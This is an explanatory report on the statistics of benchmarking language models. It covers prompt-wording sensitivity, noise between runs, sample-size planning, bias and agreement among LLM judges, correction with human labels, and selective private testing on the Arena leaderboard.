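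Later work confirms that some sensitivity remains. *Brittlebench* (2026) changed questions in existing benchmarks without altering their meaning, and found that this affected both scores and rankings across tasks, model sizes and reasoning settings, including in leading commercial models. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) found a small effect on MMLU, where accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings and wording explained 2.7% of the variance in scores. These findings are compatible, because a shift of 1.4 points will not move a model past one that is ten points better but can reorder neighbours on a leaderboard, which are often less than 1.4 points apart. A new wording changes the order of two models only if it shifts the difference between their scores enough to reverse it.

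Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026), in *One prompt is not enough*, worked out how far the wording of instructions could change a ranking in the worst case. They ran six embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that a program can search for similar texts, on 11 datasets with about 40 instructions per dataset. Any of the six could rank first, including the one that normally came last, when it got its best instructions and the others got their worst.

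This is an upper bound, because one party would have to choose the instructions for every model. When bge-large got its best instructions and the other models kept the default, it rose from fifth to third. The models were also small, with at most 0.6 billion parameters, and a few combinations of model and dataset were far more sensitive to the instructions than the rest. Everyone should know who picked the wording, because it can change a ranking, though chat models may not be as easy to reorder as these models were.

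Choosing the single best wording for a test is unreliable because the best wording can change with the sample of questions. Du, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, compared 20 wordings on three small models, using random samples of 50 to 200 questions. For Mistral 7B on MMLU, a different wording came first in each of five samples of 200 questions. For Phi-3-mini on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the rankings of the wordings had an average correlation of 0.91 between samples, but three different wordings came first across five samples. Averaging over several wordings removes the need to choose one.

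### Noise between runs

A model can answer the same question differently each time, so some testers run a benchmark several times and use the spread of the results as the margin of error. Wang criticises this practice because every run uses the same questions, so the spread leaves out the uncertainty from sampling the questions.

Repeated runs can make a model's score only so precise. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) measured this limit on a programming benchmark. The intraclass correlation, here the share of the variance in a model's scores that comes from differences between questions, was between 0.59 and 0.95. Repeats reduce only the remaining variance, so even unlimited repeats would cut the standard error of a single model's score by 23% at a correlation of 0.59 (1 − √0.59) and by less than 3% at 0.95.

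Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, in a paired comparison, the noise between runs was usually larger than the noise from sampling questions, so averaging over repeats could help a great deal. This is compatible with the apparently opposite conclusion above because the same questions tend to be hard for different models. Suppose differences between questions contribute 0.16 to the variance of each model's score and runs contribute 0.04, or 20% of the total. If the two models' average scores on the questions have a correlation of 0.9, most of the question variance cancels when we subtract one model from the other, leaving 2 × 0.16 × (1 − 0.9), or 0.032. The run variance adds up to 0.08, which is now 71% of the total.

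Wang estimates that two typical models on HumanEval must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant, if the analysis ignores that both answered the same questions. Either pairing or averaging alone reduces this threshold to 8 points, and using both reduces it to between 2 and 4 points.

Miller gives a formula for the number of questions needed to detect a difference δ with 80% power at the 5% level, if each model answers every question *K* times:

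*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ_A²/*K* + σ_B²/*K*) / δ²

Here ω² is the variance between questions in the difference between the two models' average scores, and σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances between runs in each model's scores. In Miller's example, a model's chance of answering a question correctly is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the two models' chances have a correlation of 0.5. This gives σ_A² = σ_B² = 1/6 and ω² = 1/12. Because of an arithmetic error, Miller's paper has 1/9 for ω², so it gives 969 instead of 727 as the number of questions needed to detect a three-point difference when there is no noise between runs.

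When results vary between runs, detecting the same three-point difference takes about 3,630 questions if each is answered once, 1,450 if each is answered four times, or 1,020 if each is answered ten times. Repeating questions therefore reduces the number of questions needed but raises the total number of answers, to about 5,800 with four answers each and 10,200 with ten.

Some testers try to remove the noise between runs by setting the temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of words, to zero. Miller advises against this. At zero, a model that had a 60% chance of getting a true-or-false question right will always get it right, and one that had a 40% chance will always get it wrong. The variance between runs disappears, but in Miller's example the variance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4, and repeating the questions can't reduce it. Testing at zero also measures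 the model at a setting its users may not have chosen. Similarly, Wang found that on CRUXEval, a test of understanding code, most of the noise came from sampling questions at a low temperature and from differences between runs at a high one, while the total was about the same.

### Right every time

A model's average score doesn't show whether it answers consistently. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The questions form 136 families of four, each with an original and three variations that have different wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

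The five best models answered 96 to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right every time across repeated tries and variations, they solved an average of 85.8% of families. Scores ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%, with GPT-6.2 Astra the highest. All five solved every family at least once in several tries, so their failures came from inconsistency rather than an inability to do the tasks.

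Requiring a model to answer each question correctly several times in a row can lower its score. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right 89% of the time. The requirement can also change which of two models ranks higher. Suppose A always answers the same 96% of questions correctly, while B has a 98% chance of answering any question correctly on each try. B leads on a single try, but if both must be right four times in a row, A still scores 96% and B drops to 92%. A company that has someone check every answer may prefer B. A company that runs the same routine task unattended could test A on that task beforehand and know whether it will work.

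The stricter measure spreads the leaders over 12 points instead of two, but it has fewer observations. With 136 families, a score of 86% has a margin of error of about ±6 points. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models, from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, failed it at least once in four tries. The scores therefore don't estimate how often models fail on easy questions in general. Models may also be more likely to fail questions that their predecessors failed, so a different panel of five could have produced a somewhat different order.

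### Dividing a fixed budget

Suppose a buyer wants to compare two models and can afford 2,000 answers from each. The buyer asks *N* questions, collects *M* answers to each, and spreads *V* wordings evenly over the questions, always giving both models the same wording of the same question. The variance of the difference in accuracy is then about

*a*/*N* + *b*/*V* + *c*/(*N* × *M*)

The first number, *a*, is the variance of the difference from question to question. The second, *b*, is the variance that changes of wording cause in the difference over the whole test, and *c* is the remaining variance between answers to the same question. The table uses *a* = 1/12 and *c* = 1/3 from the corrected example. It sets *b* to 0.0001, so a new wording typically shifts the difference by one percentage point.

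| Questions | Answers per question | Wordings in the whole test | 95% margin for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 | 1 | ±5.1 points |
| 200 | 10 | 10 | ±4.8 points |
| 2,000 | 1 | 1 | ±3.4 points |
| 1,000 | 2 | 10 | ±3.2 points |
| 2,000 | 1 | 10 | ±2.9 points |

The best plan is to ask as many different questions as possible, once each, and to divide them among ten wordings. This takes no more answers than using a single wording. With a single wording, even 2,000 questions give a wider margin than 1,000 questions divided among ten wordings, because adding questions does not reduce *b*.

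If only 200 questions exist, collecting more answers to each still narrows the margin, from ±9.2 points with one answer per question in a single wording to ±4.8 with ten answers in ten wordings. Further answers help little, because the questions alone account for a margin of about ±4. New wordings help more than repeats because they average out the effects of phrasing, including those specific to one question, as well as random variation between runs.

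Writing and checking new questions also costs money. If one question costs as much as *f* answers, the best number of answers per question is about √(*f* × *c*/*a*). With the values above, *c*/*a* is 4, so a question that costs as much as nine answers is worth asking about six times.

A small pilot can estimate *a* and *c*. The buyer might ask both models 100 questions and collect four answers to each question from each model. The variance between answers to the same question, summed over the two models, estimates *c*. To estimate *a*, the buyer can average the difference between the models on each question, take the variance of those averages across questions, and subtract *c*/4. The pilot is too small to estimate *b*, because with *c* at 1/3 and one answer per question, the average difference for each wording would have a standard error of about 6 points. Using ten or more wordings from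 the start takes little extra work and divides *b* by at least ten, whatever its size.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* tested this kind of planning on MMLU. Choosing the numbers of questions, wordings and repeats from estimated variances roughly halved the error with the same number of model calls. The paper's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy at least 97% of the time, while intervals that ignored wording contained it only 91% and 93% of the time at the two smallest budgets.

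If the questions come in groups, such as several about the same passage, the buyer should add new groups before adding questions to old ones. Suppose the differences between the models on questions about the same passage have a correlation of 0.5. Ten questions on one passage then carry as much information as 1.8 independent questions, and adding ten more on that passage would raise this only to 1.9.

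## Checking the ranking with other judges

A buyer who collects 2,000 answers from each model still needs a way to decide which answers are better. An answer key is enough for a multiple-choice test, but open-ended requests need a judge. Judges' errors are either noise, which is chance variation from one verdict to the next, or bias, which is a consistent preference for some models or kinds of answer.

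Suppose the people whose opinion matters would choose model A over model B with probability *q*, and a judge chooses A with probability *p*. After *n* verdicts, the typical error in the judge's estimate of A's win rate is

√((*p* − *q*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

More verdicts reduce the sampling error but not the judge's bias. If people prefer A 55% of the time and the judge prefers it 48% of the time, the typical error is 8.6 points after 100 verdicts and still 7.0 after 10,000. The extra verdicts also make the result more misleading, because the interval narrows around the wrong value. After 100 verdicts, the 95% interval for A's win rate runs from 38% to 58%, which includes the correct 55%. After 10,000, it runs from 47% to 49%, too narrow to include it.

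It is tempting to check a judge by counting how often its verdicts match people's. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which allows for matches that would happen by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, but it can be a poor guide to whether a judge ranks models as people do. Suppose people prefer A in 60 of 100 comparisons, and a judge agrees with them 60% of the time, whichever model they chose. The judge then prefers A in 52 comparisons. Its kappa is only 0.19, but it still ranks A first, although A's lead is a fifth as large as it was with people and takes about 25 times as many comparisons to detect. Now suppose people prefer A in 52 of 100 comparisons, and another judge disagrees with them in only three, choosing B each time. That judge ranks B first, by 51 to 49,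 even though its kappa is 0.94.

### Five judges and 4,000 votes

Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, measured both kinds of agreement on the same data. They took 4,000 comparisons from Arena's public file of 2025 votes, covering 33 pairs among nine models. Each comparison had one vote, and they left out tied votes. Five language models judged every comparison twice, once with the answers in each order. If a judge's two verdicts favoured different models, or either was a tie, the result counted as a tie.

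Han and Kim preregistered the study, fixing their hypotheses, judge prompt and analysis before collecting the verdicts. They predicted that the judges would often disagree with individual votes (median kappa below 0.6) but would rank the models much as the voters did (median tau above 0.8).

| Judge | Kappa with votes | Tau with voters' ranking | Pairs reversed, of 36 | Same verdict in both orders |
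|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 2 | 85.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 2 | 83.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 6 | 87.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 6 | 89.4% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 15 | 78.5% |
| Majority of the five | 0.27 | 0.78 | 4 | |

The first half of the prediction held, but the second failed, with a median tau of 0.67. A majority vote of all five judges did worse than either of the two best judges alone. A judge's consistency did not predict its agreement with the voters either. Opus changed its verdict least often when the answers swapped places, but it reversed three times as many pairs as Haiku.

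Many people without human votes check a result by repeating it with a judge from another company. To test this method, Han and Kim used the 23 pairs of models with a significant difference in human votes. They counted how often a judge also found a significant difference, and how often it favoured the same model as the voters.

| Judge | Significant results, of 23 | Same direction as voters |
|---|---|---|
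| Haiku | 23 | 22 |
| Flash-Lite | 23 | 22 |
| Luna | 14 | 7 |
| Haiku and Flash-Lite agree | 23 | 22 |
| Haiku and Luna agree | 8 | 7 |
| Flash-Lite and Luna agree | 8 | 7 |
| Majority of the five | 21 | 20 |

On average, requiring a second judge raised the share of correct results from 80% to 90%. All of the gain came from screening out Luna's mistakes. Someone who started with Haiku and added Luna would have lost 15 of 23 results without becoming more accurate. Haiku and Flash-Lite each made one mistake, and it was the same one, so comparing them would not have exposed it. Without human votes, a user who sees two judges agree cannot tell whether the second judge screened out mistakes, only reduced the number of results, or shared the first judge's mistake.

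Whether more verdicts helped depended on the judge. On the 23 pairs where voters preferred one model by at least 60 to 40, Haiku and Flash-Lite reliably reproduced the voters' choice on 22 of them with 25 verdicts. On eight pairs, it took 50 or more human votes to do the same, even though Han and Kim drew those votes from the same set that defined the right answer. Sonnet, Opus and Luna failed to reach the voters' choice reliably on 6, 8 and 16 pairs, respectively, with up to 100 verdicts.

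The study is small. With nine models, a tau of 0.89 and one of 0.67 differ by only four reversed pairs, and every judge's tau was within the range that random disagreement could produce. Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, which may explain its poor results. The benefit of a second judge depended entirely on Luna. Han and Kim dropped a sixth judge for practical reasons, after seeing some of the results. Each comparison had only one vote, so a disagreement could be the voter's mistake rather than the judge's.

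### Why some judges agree

Other studies found much closer agreement. In *Magis-Bench*, Pires, Bonás and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models 74 questions from Brazilian exams for aspiring magistrates. Four language models scored the answers from 0 to 10 against the examiners' official marking schemes, and the average tau between their rankings was 0.91. *ARE-bench*, by Lin, Ren and colleagues (2026), tests whether agents can continue researchers' unfinished projects. It compared three judges' rankings of seven models on 20 tasks. Spearman's correlation between the rankings was 0.93 to 0.96 when models earned credit for each checklist item they passed, and averaged 0.90 when a task counted only if the model passed every item.

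Neither study compared the judges with people, so the figures show only that language models agreed with one another. Some of that agreement comes from wide gaps between the tested models. Average scores on Magis-Bench ran from 1.82 to 6.97, and almost any judge can separate models that far apart. The six models in places 10 to 15 had averages within 0.34 points of each other. Two of the judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, put seven pairs of those models in the same order and seven in opposite orders, with one tie. Their tau is therefore zero for these six models, compared with about 0.9 for the full ranking.

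Wide gaps are not always enough, since Opus 5.5 failed on eight of Han and Kim's 23 clear-cut pairs. The task may matter too. Han and Kim asked which answer better served the user, while the other two studies gave judges a marking scheme or a list of yes-or-no checks. In ARE-bench, two judges, DeepSeek and Qwen, gave the same verdict on 92.8% of 9,874 checklist items (kappa 0.72). In 648 of their 715 disagreements, DeepSeek failed an item that Qwen passed. This strictness affects all models, so it can leave the ranking unchanged. But DeepSeek passed 82% of items and Qwen 88%, and that difference could decide whether a model meets a fixed pass mark.

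A detailed checklist also moves part of the judging to whoever writes it. Pires and colleagues tested their judges on answers written by a model that had access to the marking schemes, and every judge gave them nearly full marks. This shows that the judges followed the schemes, but not that they would recognise a good legal argument the examiners had not thought of.

Judges may also agree because they share a bias. Han and Kim describe a study in which Arena had twelve models judge 1,460 comparisons from 2026. The judges agreed with each other far more often than with the human voter. Even when all twelve chose the same answer, the voter chose it only 60.6% of the time. In Han and Kim's own data, three judges from different companies all disagreed with the voter in 15.8% of the comparisons where none of them called a tie. If each judge had disagreed with the voter independently, this would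 have happened in only 3.5% of them.

Correlated errors limit how much information extra judges add, just as they do for repeated votes by one user. By the same formula, nine judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.44 give about as much information as two independent judges. Leaving out one judge at a time is a weak check for the same reason. When Pires and colleagues did this with a panel of four, tau with the full panel's ranking never fell below 0.976, but each reduced panel kept three of the judges and any bias they shared.

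### Judges that favour certain models

Arena (2026) reports that language models acting as judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than humans do. For example, if people chose a model's answers in 40 of 100 comparisons, the model would choose its own answers in 68. According to Han and Kim, Arena also found that most judges favoured models from the same family.

Han and Kim measured the same tendency by company. The figures below cover only matchups against other companies' models. Each is the judge's average score for a company's models minus the voters' average score, in percentage points.

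| Judge | Anthropic's models | Google's models | OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +10.1 | +8.1 | −1.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +7.2 | +9.1 | +0.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −10.4 | +12.6 | +9.9 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +24.5 | −11.4 | −7.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | −11.0 | +15.5 | +12.5 |

Opus, Sonnet and Flash-Lite favoured their own company's models, but Haiku marked down Anthropic's models, and Luna strongly favoured Anthropic's models over OpenAI's. Checking only for self-preference would have missed the largest bias in the table.

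The table also gives reason to doubt the two best judges, Haiku and Flash-Lite. Voters had put models from Google and OpenAI in the first four places and Anthropic's three models in the last three. Both judges shared that preference more strongly than the voters, so their biases widened the gaps instead of reversing them. The wider gaps probably help explain why 25 verdicts were so often enough. If voters had put Anthropic's models first, the same two judges might have done badly. A high tau on one set of models is therefore weak evidence that a judge will rank another set correctly.

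A high score for a judge's own answer doesn't prove self-preference, because the answer may be good or the judge may be lenient with every model. On Magis-Bench, Gemini 3 Pro scored itself 0.62 points above the average of the other three judges. But it exceeded the others' scores for Claude Opus 4.5 by even more, 0.68 points, so its score for itself is consistent with general leniency.

There is no easy way to remove self-preference. Leaving out comparisons that involve the judge's own company would have removed 31 to 63% of Han and Kim's sample. Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tried to disguise who had written each answer. Replacing a few words with synonyms reduced the bias, but it returned when they removed the differences in style more thoroughly. Choosing a judge from another company may not be enough either. Li (2026), in *Preference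 Leakage*, found that judges also favour related "student" models, such as those that learned from the judge's output. A buyer also can't assume that a stronger judge will be fairer. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which greater capability did not reduce self-preference and sometimes made it worse.

Presentation also affects judges' verdicts. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* that Google's guidance on auditing judges lists a preference for longer answers, sensitivity to the order of the options, and too much weight on grammar and formatting. Soumik compared five judges in *Judging the Judges* and found that style mattered far more than position. Most preferred formatted text to plain prose. Three judges preferred longer answers, Claude Sonnet 4 preferred shorter ones, and GPT-4o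 was nearly neutral on length.

Soumik found that position matters little, while Han and Kim's judges gave inconsistent verdicts in 11 to 22% of comparisons when the answers swapped places. These findings can both be true, because a judge that rates two answers equally may choose the left one in one comparison and the right one in the next. Such reversals add noise without favouring either position. Judging both orders removes the effect of a steady preference for one side and also shows how often the judge has no clear preference between the answers.

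### Rewording the judge prompt

A single judge can produce different rankings when its instructions are reworded. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) wrote four paraphrases of each of several judge prompts, and human annotators confirmed that the versions asked for the same task. When a judge repeated its work with the same prompt, agreement was almost perfect, with a kappa of 0.89 (using a version of kappa for more than two sets of ratings). Across paraphrases, kappa fell to 0.24 according to the paper's text, or an average of 0.40 according to its table. Ten people working from the same paraphrases had a kappa of 0.80.

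Subasic and colleagues then had one judge rank four models under all five versions of the prompt.

| Task | Average tau between versions | Rank positions that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness of answers (SQuAD v2) | 0.18 | 43.3% |
| Quality of summaries (SummEval) | 0.64 | 40.0% |
| MT-Bench prompt on persona-based conversations | 0.80 | 10.0% |
| Quality of conversation (Topical-Chat) | 0.83 | 10.0% |
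| MT-Bench prompt on everyday conversations (DailyDialog) | 1.00 | 0% |

The MT-Bench prompt gave the same ranking every time on one set of conversations but not on the other. Surprisingly, the ranking also varied on SQuAD v2, a reading test on which the judge could compare each answer with a reference. GPT-4o ranked anywhere from first to third, and Qwen3.6-Plus from first to fourth.

Yet the individual scores on SQuAD v2 were among the most stable in the study, while those from the MT-Bench prompt were among the least stable. The most likely explanation is that the four models did about equally well on SQuAD v2, so a few changed verdicts could reorder them. With only four models, a tau of 0.18 means that about two or three of the six pairs switched order. The result is stronger evidence that models with similar scores are hard to rank than that judges are worse at factual questions.

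No version of the prompt was consistently closest to human ratings, so searching for the best one is unlikely to help. Subasic and colleagues recommend combining versions by "plurality", which keeps a score only if more than half of the versions give it. On three datasets, this raised the correlation with human ratings to between 0.55 and 0.63, compared with 0.54 or 0.55 for a simple average. But plurality discards answers for which no score has a majority. When they kept those answers and gave them the average score, the correlation was higher than with a simple average on only one of the three datasets. When models are close, the discarded answers may determine their order, so averaging over all versions is safer.

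### People as judges

Human voters have biases and make mistakes too. Chiang and colleagues expected Chatbot Arena's users to be mostly hobbyists and researchers. In Han and Kim's sample of later votes, at least 37% of the comparisons were in a language other than English. A judge that agrees with these voters shares their preferences but may still be wrong about the facts.

A judge's ability to match individual votes is limited by how often voters agree with each other. Suppose each voter picks the more popular answer with probability *v*. Two voters then agree with probability *v*² + (1 − *v*)². If they agree 80% of the time, *v* is 0.89, so a judge that always picked the more popular answer would match 89% of votes. If they agree 70% of the time, the limit is 82%.

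This lets us test whether careless voting explains Arena's result with twelve judges. Voters matched the judges' unanimous choices only 60.6% of the time. If those choices were always the more popular answers, two voters would agree with each other at most 61% of the time, leaving ties aside. When Chiang and colleagues asked experts to judge earlier Arena comparisons again, the experts agreed with the original voters 72 to 83% of the time. This suggests that the twelve judges share a bias, but the earlier comparisons were easier to judge because they pitted GPT-4 Turbo against weaker models. A second vote on each of the 2026 comparisons would settle the question.

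Careless or dishonest votes can also change a ranking directly. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, found that models could move by up to five places if 10% of an arena's votes were of poor quality. If those votes are random and spread evenly over all models, they add noise and shrink every lead by about a tenth, but they don't favour any model. They do more harm when they are concentrated on one model. A model that wins 60% of its votes would win 59% if a tenth of all its votes became coin flips, and its rating would fall by about seven points. That drop would move Claude Opus 5.5 from fifth place to tenth in Arena's late-November table.

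### Weighting judges without human votes

Instead of counting all judges equally, one can estimate how well each of them tells models apart. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, add one number per judge to the Bradley–Terry model. The chance that judge *k* prefers model *i* to model *j* is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ_k(s_i − s_j)))

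Here s is a model's score and γ_k is the judge's discrimination, which must be positive. If two models' scores differ by 0.5, a judge with γ = 2 picks the better one 73% of the time, and a judge with γ = 0.1 does so 51% of the time. Doubling every γ and halving every score would leave all predictions unchanged. Xu, Tan and colleagues therefore require that the scores sum to zero and that the logarithms of the γs also sum to zero.

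The program estimates the models' scores together with each judge's discrimination, γ. A judge whose verdicts fit the common ranking gets a high γ and has more influence on the scores, while a judge whose verdicts look random has almost no influence. In simulations with judges of varying quality, the ordinary Bradley–Terry model's intervals contained the true scores less and less often as the data grew. The judge-aware model's intervals contained them close to 95% of the time, but the simulated judges followed its formula exactly, which favored that model.

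Xu, Tan and colleagues also had ten language models judge Chatbot Arena data on 20 models. Weighting the judges produced a ranking with a Spearman's correlation of 0.996 with the ranking from human votes, compared with 0.970 when all judges counted equally. Weighting also moved GPT-4 from third place to first, which the researchers treat as a correction. But GPT-4 scored 0.728 and Claude-v1 scored 0.725, with intervals about 0.4 wide, so the two are statistically tied. In another test, with six weak judges and two strong ones, weighting raised the correlation with a reference ranking from 0.83 to 0.92. However, the reference ranking was made by applying the same weighted method to all the data, which gave that method an advantage.

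The main weakness is that γ measures how well a judge fits the common order, which may be wrong. If eight of ten judges reward long answers, they will tend to get high weights and the other two low ones. Xu, Tan and colleagues note that their model assumes independent errors, and they leave shared biases to future work. The model also gives each judge a single γ for all models, so it cannot represent a judge that is accurate in general but favours its own company's models. In Han and Kim's study, three judges favoured Anthropic's models more than voters did and two favoured them less. No calculation based only on the judges' verdicts could have shown which group was closer to the voters.

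### Correcting a judge with human labels

A small sample of human verdicts can supply the missing information. Suppose a language model judges 10,000 comparisons between A and B, and people judge a random 400 of them. A corrected estimate of A's win rate is

*h* + λ(*j*_all − *j*_400)

where *h* is the share of the 400 that A wins with people, *j*_400 is its share of the same 400 with the language model, and *j*_all is its share of all 10,000. The weight λ depends on how closely the two sets of verdicts are related.

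Suppose people choose A in 49% of the 400, while the language model chooses it in 55% of those and 56% of all 10,000. If the correlation between the people's verdicts and the model's is 0.6, the best λ is about 0.6, and the corrected estimate is 49 + 0.6 × (56 − 55), or 49.6%. The language model's verdicts alone would give 56% with a margin of ±1 point, a clear win for A. The corrected estimate has a margin of about ±4 points, which is too wide to tell whether people prefer A.

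A language model judge saves little human work unless its verdicts correlate strongly with human ones. If the correlation is ρ and the model judges a very large number of comparisons, *n* human labels give about as much information as *n*/(1 − ρ²) labels would alone. With 400 labels, this is equivalent to 440 at a correlation of 0.3, 625 at 0.6 and 1,110 at 0.8. Kappa is close to the correlation when verdicts split about evenly between two models, so even the best judge in Han and Kim's study would have added the equivalent of only about 40 labels to 400. The best set-up in Soumik's tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash with a combination of bias corrections, cost about a tenth of a cent per verdict. Its kappa of 0.55 would make 400 labels equivalent to about 570.

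Han and Kim cite a proof by Dorner and colleagues that when a judge is no more accurate than the models it evaluates, no correction of this kind can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. That condition is likely to hold for tests of the newest models, because no stronger model is available to judge them.

A labelled sample is often more useful for choosing a judge. In Han and Kim's study, Luna's kappa of 0.05 corresponds to matching roughly 52% of votes, and Flash-Lite's 0.30 to roughly 65%. With 400 labels, the margin on that difference is about ±7 points, which is narrow enough to reject Luna in favour of Flash-Lite but far too wide to choose between Flash-Lite and Haiku.

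### Choosing judges and reporting disagreement

1. Decide whose preferences the ranking should reflect, and have those people judge a random sample of comparisons between the models under test. A hospital would ask its own staff. Collect a second verdict on some of the comparisons to find out how often people agree with each other.

2. Try at least two language models as judges, preferably from companies that made none of the models under test. Judge every pair of answers in both orders, and spread the comparisons over several versions of the judge prompt. Where a correct answer or a clear requirement exists, give it to the judge.

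3. Compare each judge with the human verdicts separately for each model or company. If 150 of the labelled comparisons pit one company's models against others, and the judge disagrees with people a third of the time, the margin on its bias is about ±9 points. That would reveal a lean as large as Luna's towards Anthropic, but could miss one the size of Opus's. Overall agreement can hide both.

4. Settle on the judges, their exact versions and settings, and the prompts before computing the full ranking. Someone who tries five judges and keeps the most pleasing result has introduced a new bias. Repeat the human check when the judge or the set of models changes.

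5. Publish each judge's ranking alongside the combined one, with the share of ties and refusals. Report which of the leading models change places, as well as the overall tau. If the judges disagree about first place and the human sample cannot settle it, list both models as possible winners. A judge with a known bias should not get an equal vote just to make the panel larger.

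## Checking which models and results were submitted

Every check so far starts from published scores. A developer can inflate a score by testing several versions of a model and publishing only the best result, even if every vote is legitimate. The margin of error does not account for this inflation.

### The best of several equally good versions

When a developer tests several versions with the same true score and publishes the highest result, the published version is simply the luckiest one. If the errors are independent and follow the normal curve, the average gain is:

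| Equally good versions tested | Gain in standard errors | Gain at a margin of ±5 | Gain at a margin of ±15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1 point | 4 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 4 points | 12 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 5 points | 15 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 6 points | 17 points |

Choosing the best of 27 versions raises the score by about as much as the printed margin of error. The gain grows slowly after that, reaching 2.5 standard errors for a hundred versions. The same selection inflates the winner's score in an open comparison, but readers can count the entries and correct for it. When only one version is shown, they don't know how many were tested, so they can't tell whether to subtract nothing or 15 points.

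New votes shrink the gain. With 3,000 decisive votes against equally strong opponents, a score has a standard error of 6.3 points, so the best-scoring of 27 equally strong versions starts about 13 points too high. If all votes count equally, 3,000 new votes after release halve that gain, and 27,000 new votes cut it to about one point. An operator could remove it immediately by counting only votes cast after release. Restarting a count is practical. In July 2026, Arena recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards.

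### Versions that really differ

In practice, a developer's versions differ in quality as well as luck. Let *d* be the standard deviation of their true scores, *s* the standard error of each measured score, and *c* the gain in standard errors from the table. On average, the best result exceeds the versions' average true score by

*c* × √(*d*² + *s*²)

The real part of this total is *c* × *d*²/√(*d*² + *s*²), and the part due to luck is *c* × *s*²/√(*d*² + *s*²). With 50 versions, a *d* of 20 points and an *s* of 6.3 points, the total is 47 points, of which 43 are real and 4 are due to luck.

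So a developer who picks the best of several different versions mostly ends up with a better model, at least for Arena's voters. In a statement reported by The Decoder, LMArena said it is good if testing helps models suit millions of people's preferences. But other users may not share those preferences, and they may not get the version that won. In April 2025, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised its experimental Llama 4 Maverick to appeal to human voters. LMArena then added the downloadable version.

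In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) tested how much a model can gain from this kind of tuning. They trained three copies of a small model, taking 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples from Arena conversations. On ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult Arena requests with GPT-4o as judge, the copies won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of comparisons with Llama 3.1 8B. The improvement did not carry over to MMLU, the general-knowledge test, where they scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%. This may be partly because requests on Arena recur. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the requests their employer's models received in December 2024 were repeated word for word in January.

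### The evidence on private testing

*The Leaderboard Illusion* is the main outside study of how Arena handles submissions. Several of its authors, including the first, work for Cohere, which submits models to Arena, as the paper discloses. The others come from universities and a non-profit institute. The study combines about two million comparisons with past copies of the leaderboard, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025.

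Public data leave out private tests, so Singh and colleagues also collected 5,864 comparisons from the site between January and March 2025. They asked the anonymous models in each comparison to identify themselves. They found 27 private models from Meta on the main arena shortly before the Llama 4 release, and 16 more on the arena for images. Google had 10, Amazon had 7, and academic laboratories had none.

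A model's replies about its identity are imperfect evidence of what it is. Some of LMArena's test systems, which forward requests to other models, answered that they were ChatGPT, and a few of the Meta attributions rest on only one or two replies. Still, most of Meta's 27 main-arena models named Meta or Llama at least nine times, so the count is unlikely to be far off. The count does not show the private models' scores or how many of them were candidates for the same place on the leaderboard.

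Singh and colleagues then submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B as a test. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. Each score had a standard error of about 11 points, so the 17-point difference is only 1.1 times its own standard error and could easily be due to chance. But a developer who always published the higher of two such scores would gain six points on average. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, a difference of 2.2 standard errors, which is probably at least partly real.

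The paper also found that Arena showed some models far more often than others. On each provider's highest day, one Google model and one OpenAI model each appeared in 34% of the sampled comparisons, while Reka's highest figure was 3.3%. Because these are maximums based on 100 to 150 comparisons a day, luck inflates them, but not enough to explain a tenfold difference. Arena's weighting can correct scores for unequal pairing, but a company whose models appear more often still receives more user requests that it can learn from. By the paper's estimate, OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%.

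### LMArena's response

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputed six claims:

| Subject | Singh and colleagues | LMArena |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from private testing | About 50 points from 20 versions | About 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero with new votes |
| Identical models | Scores can differ noticeably | The difference is within the margins of error |
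| Who can test privately | A few preferred providers | Any provider, as far as capacity allows |
| The rules | Unstated | Public since 1 March 2024 |
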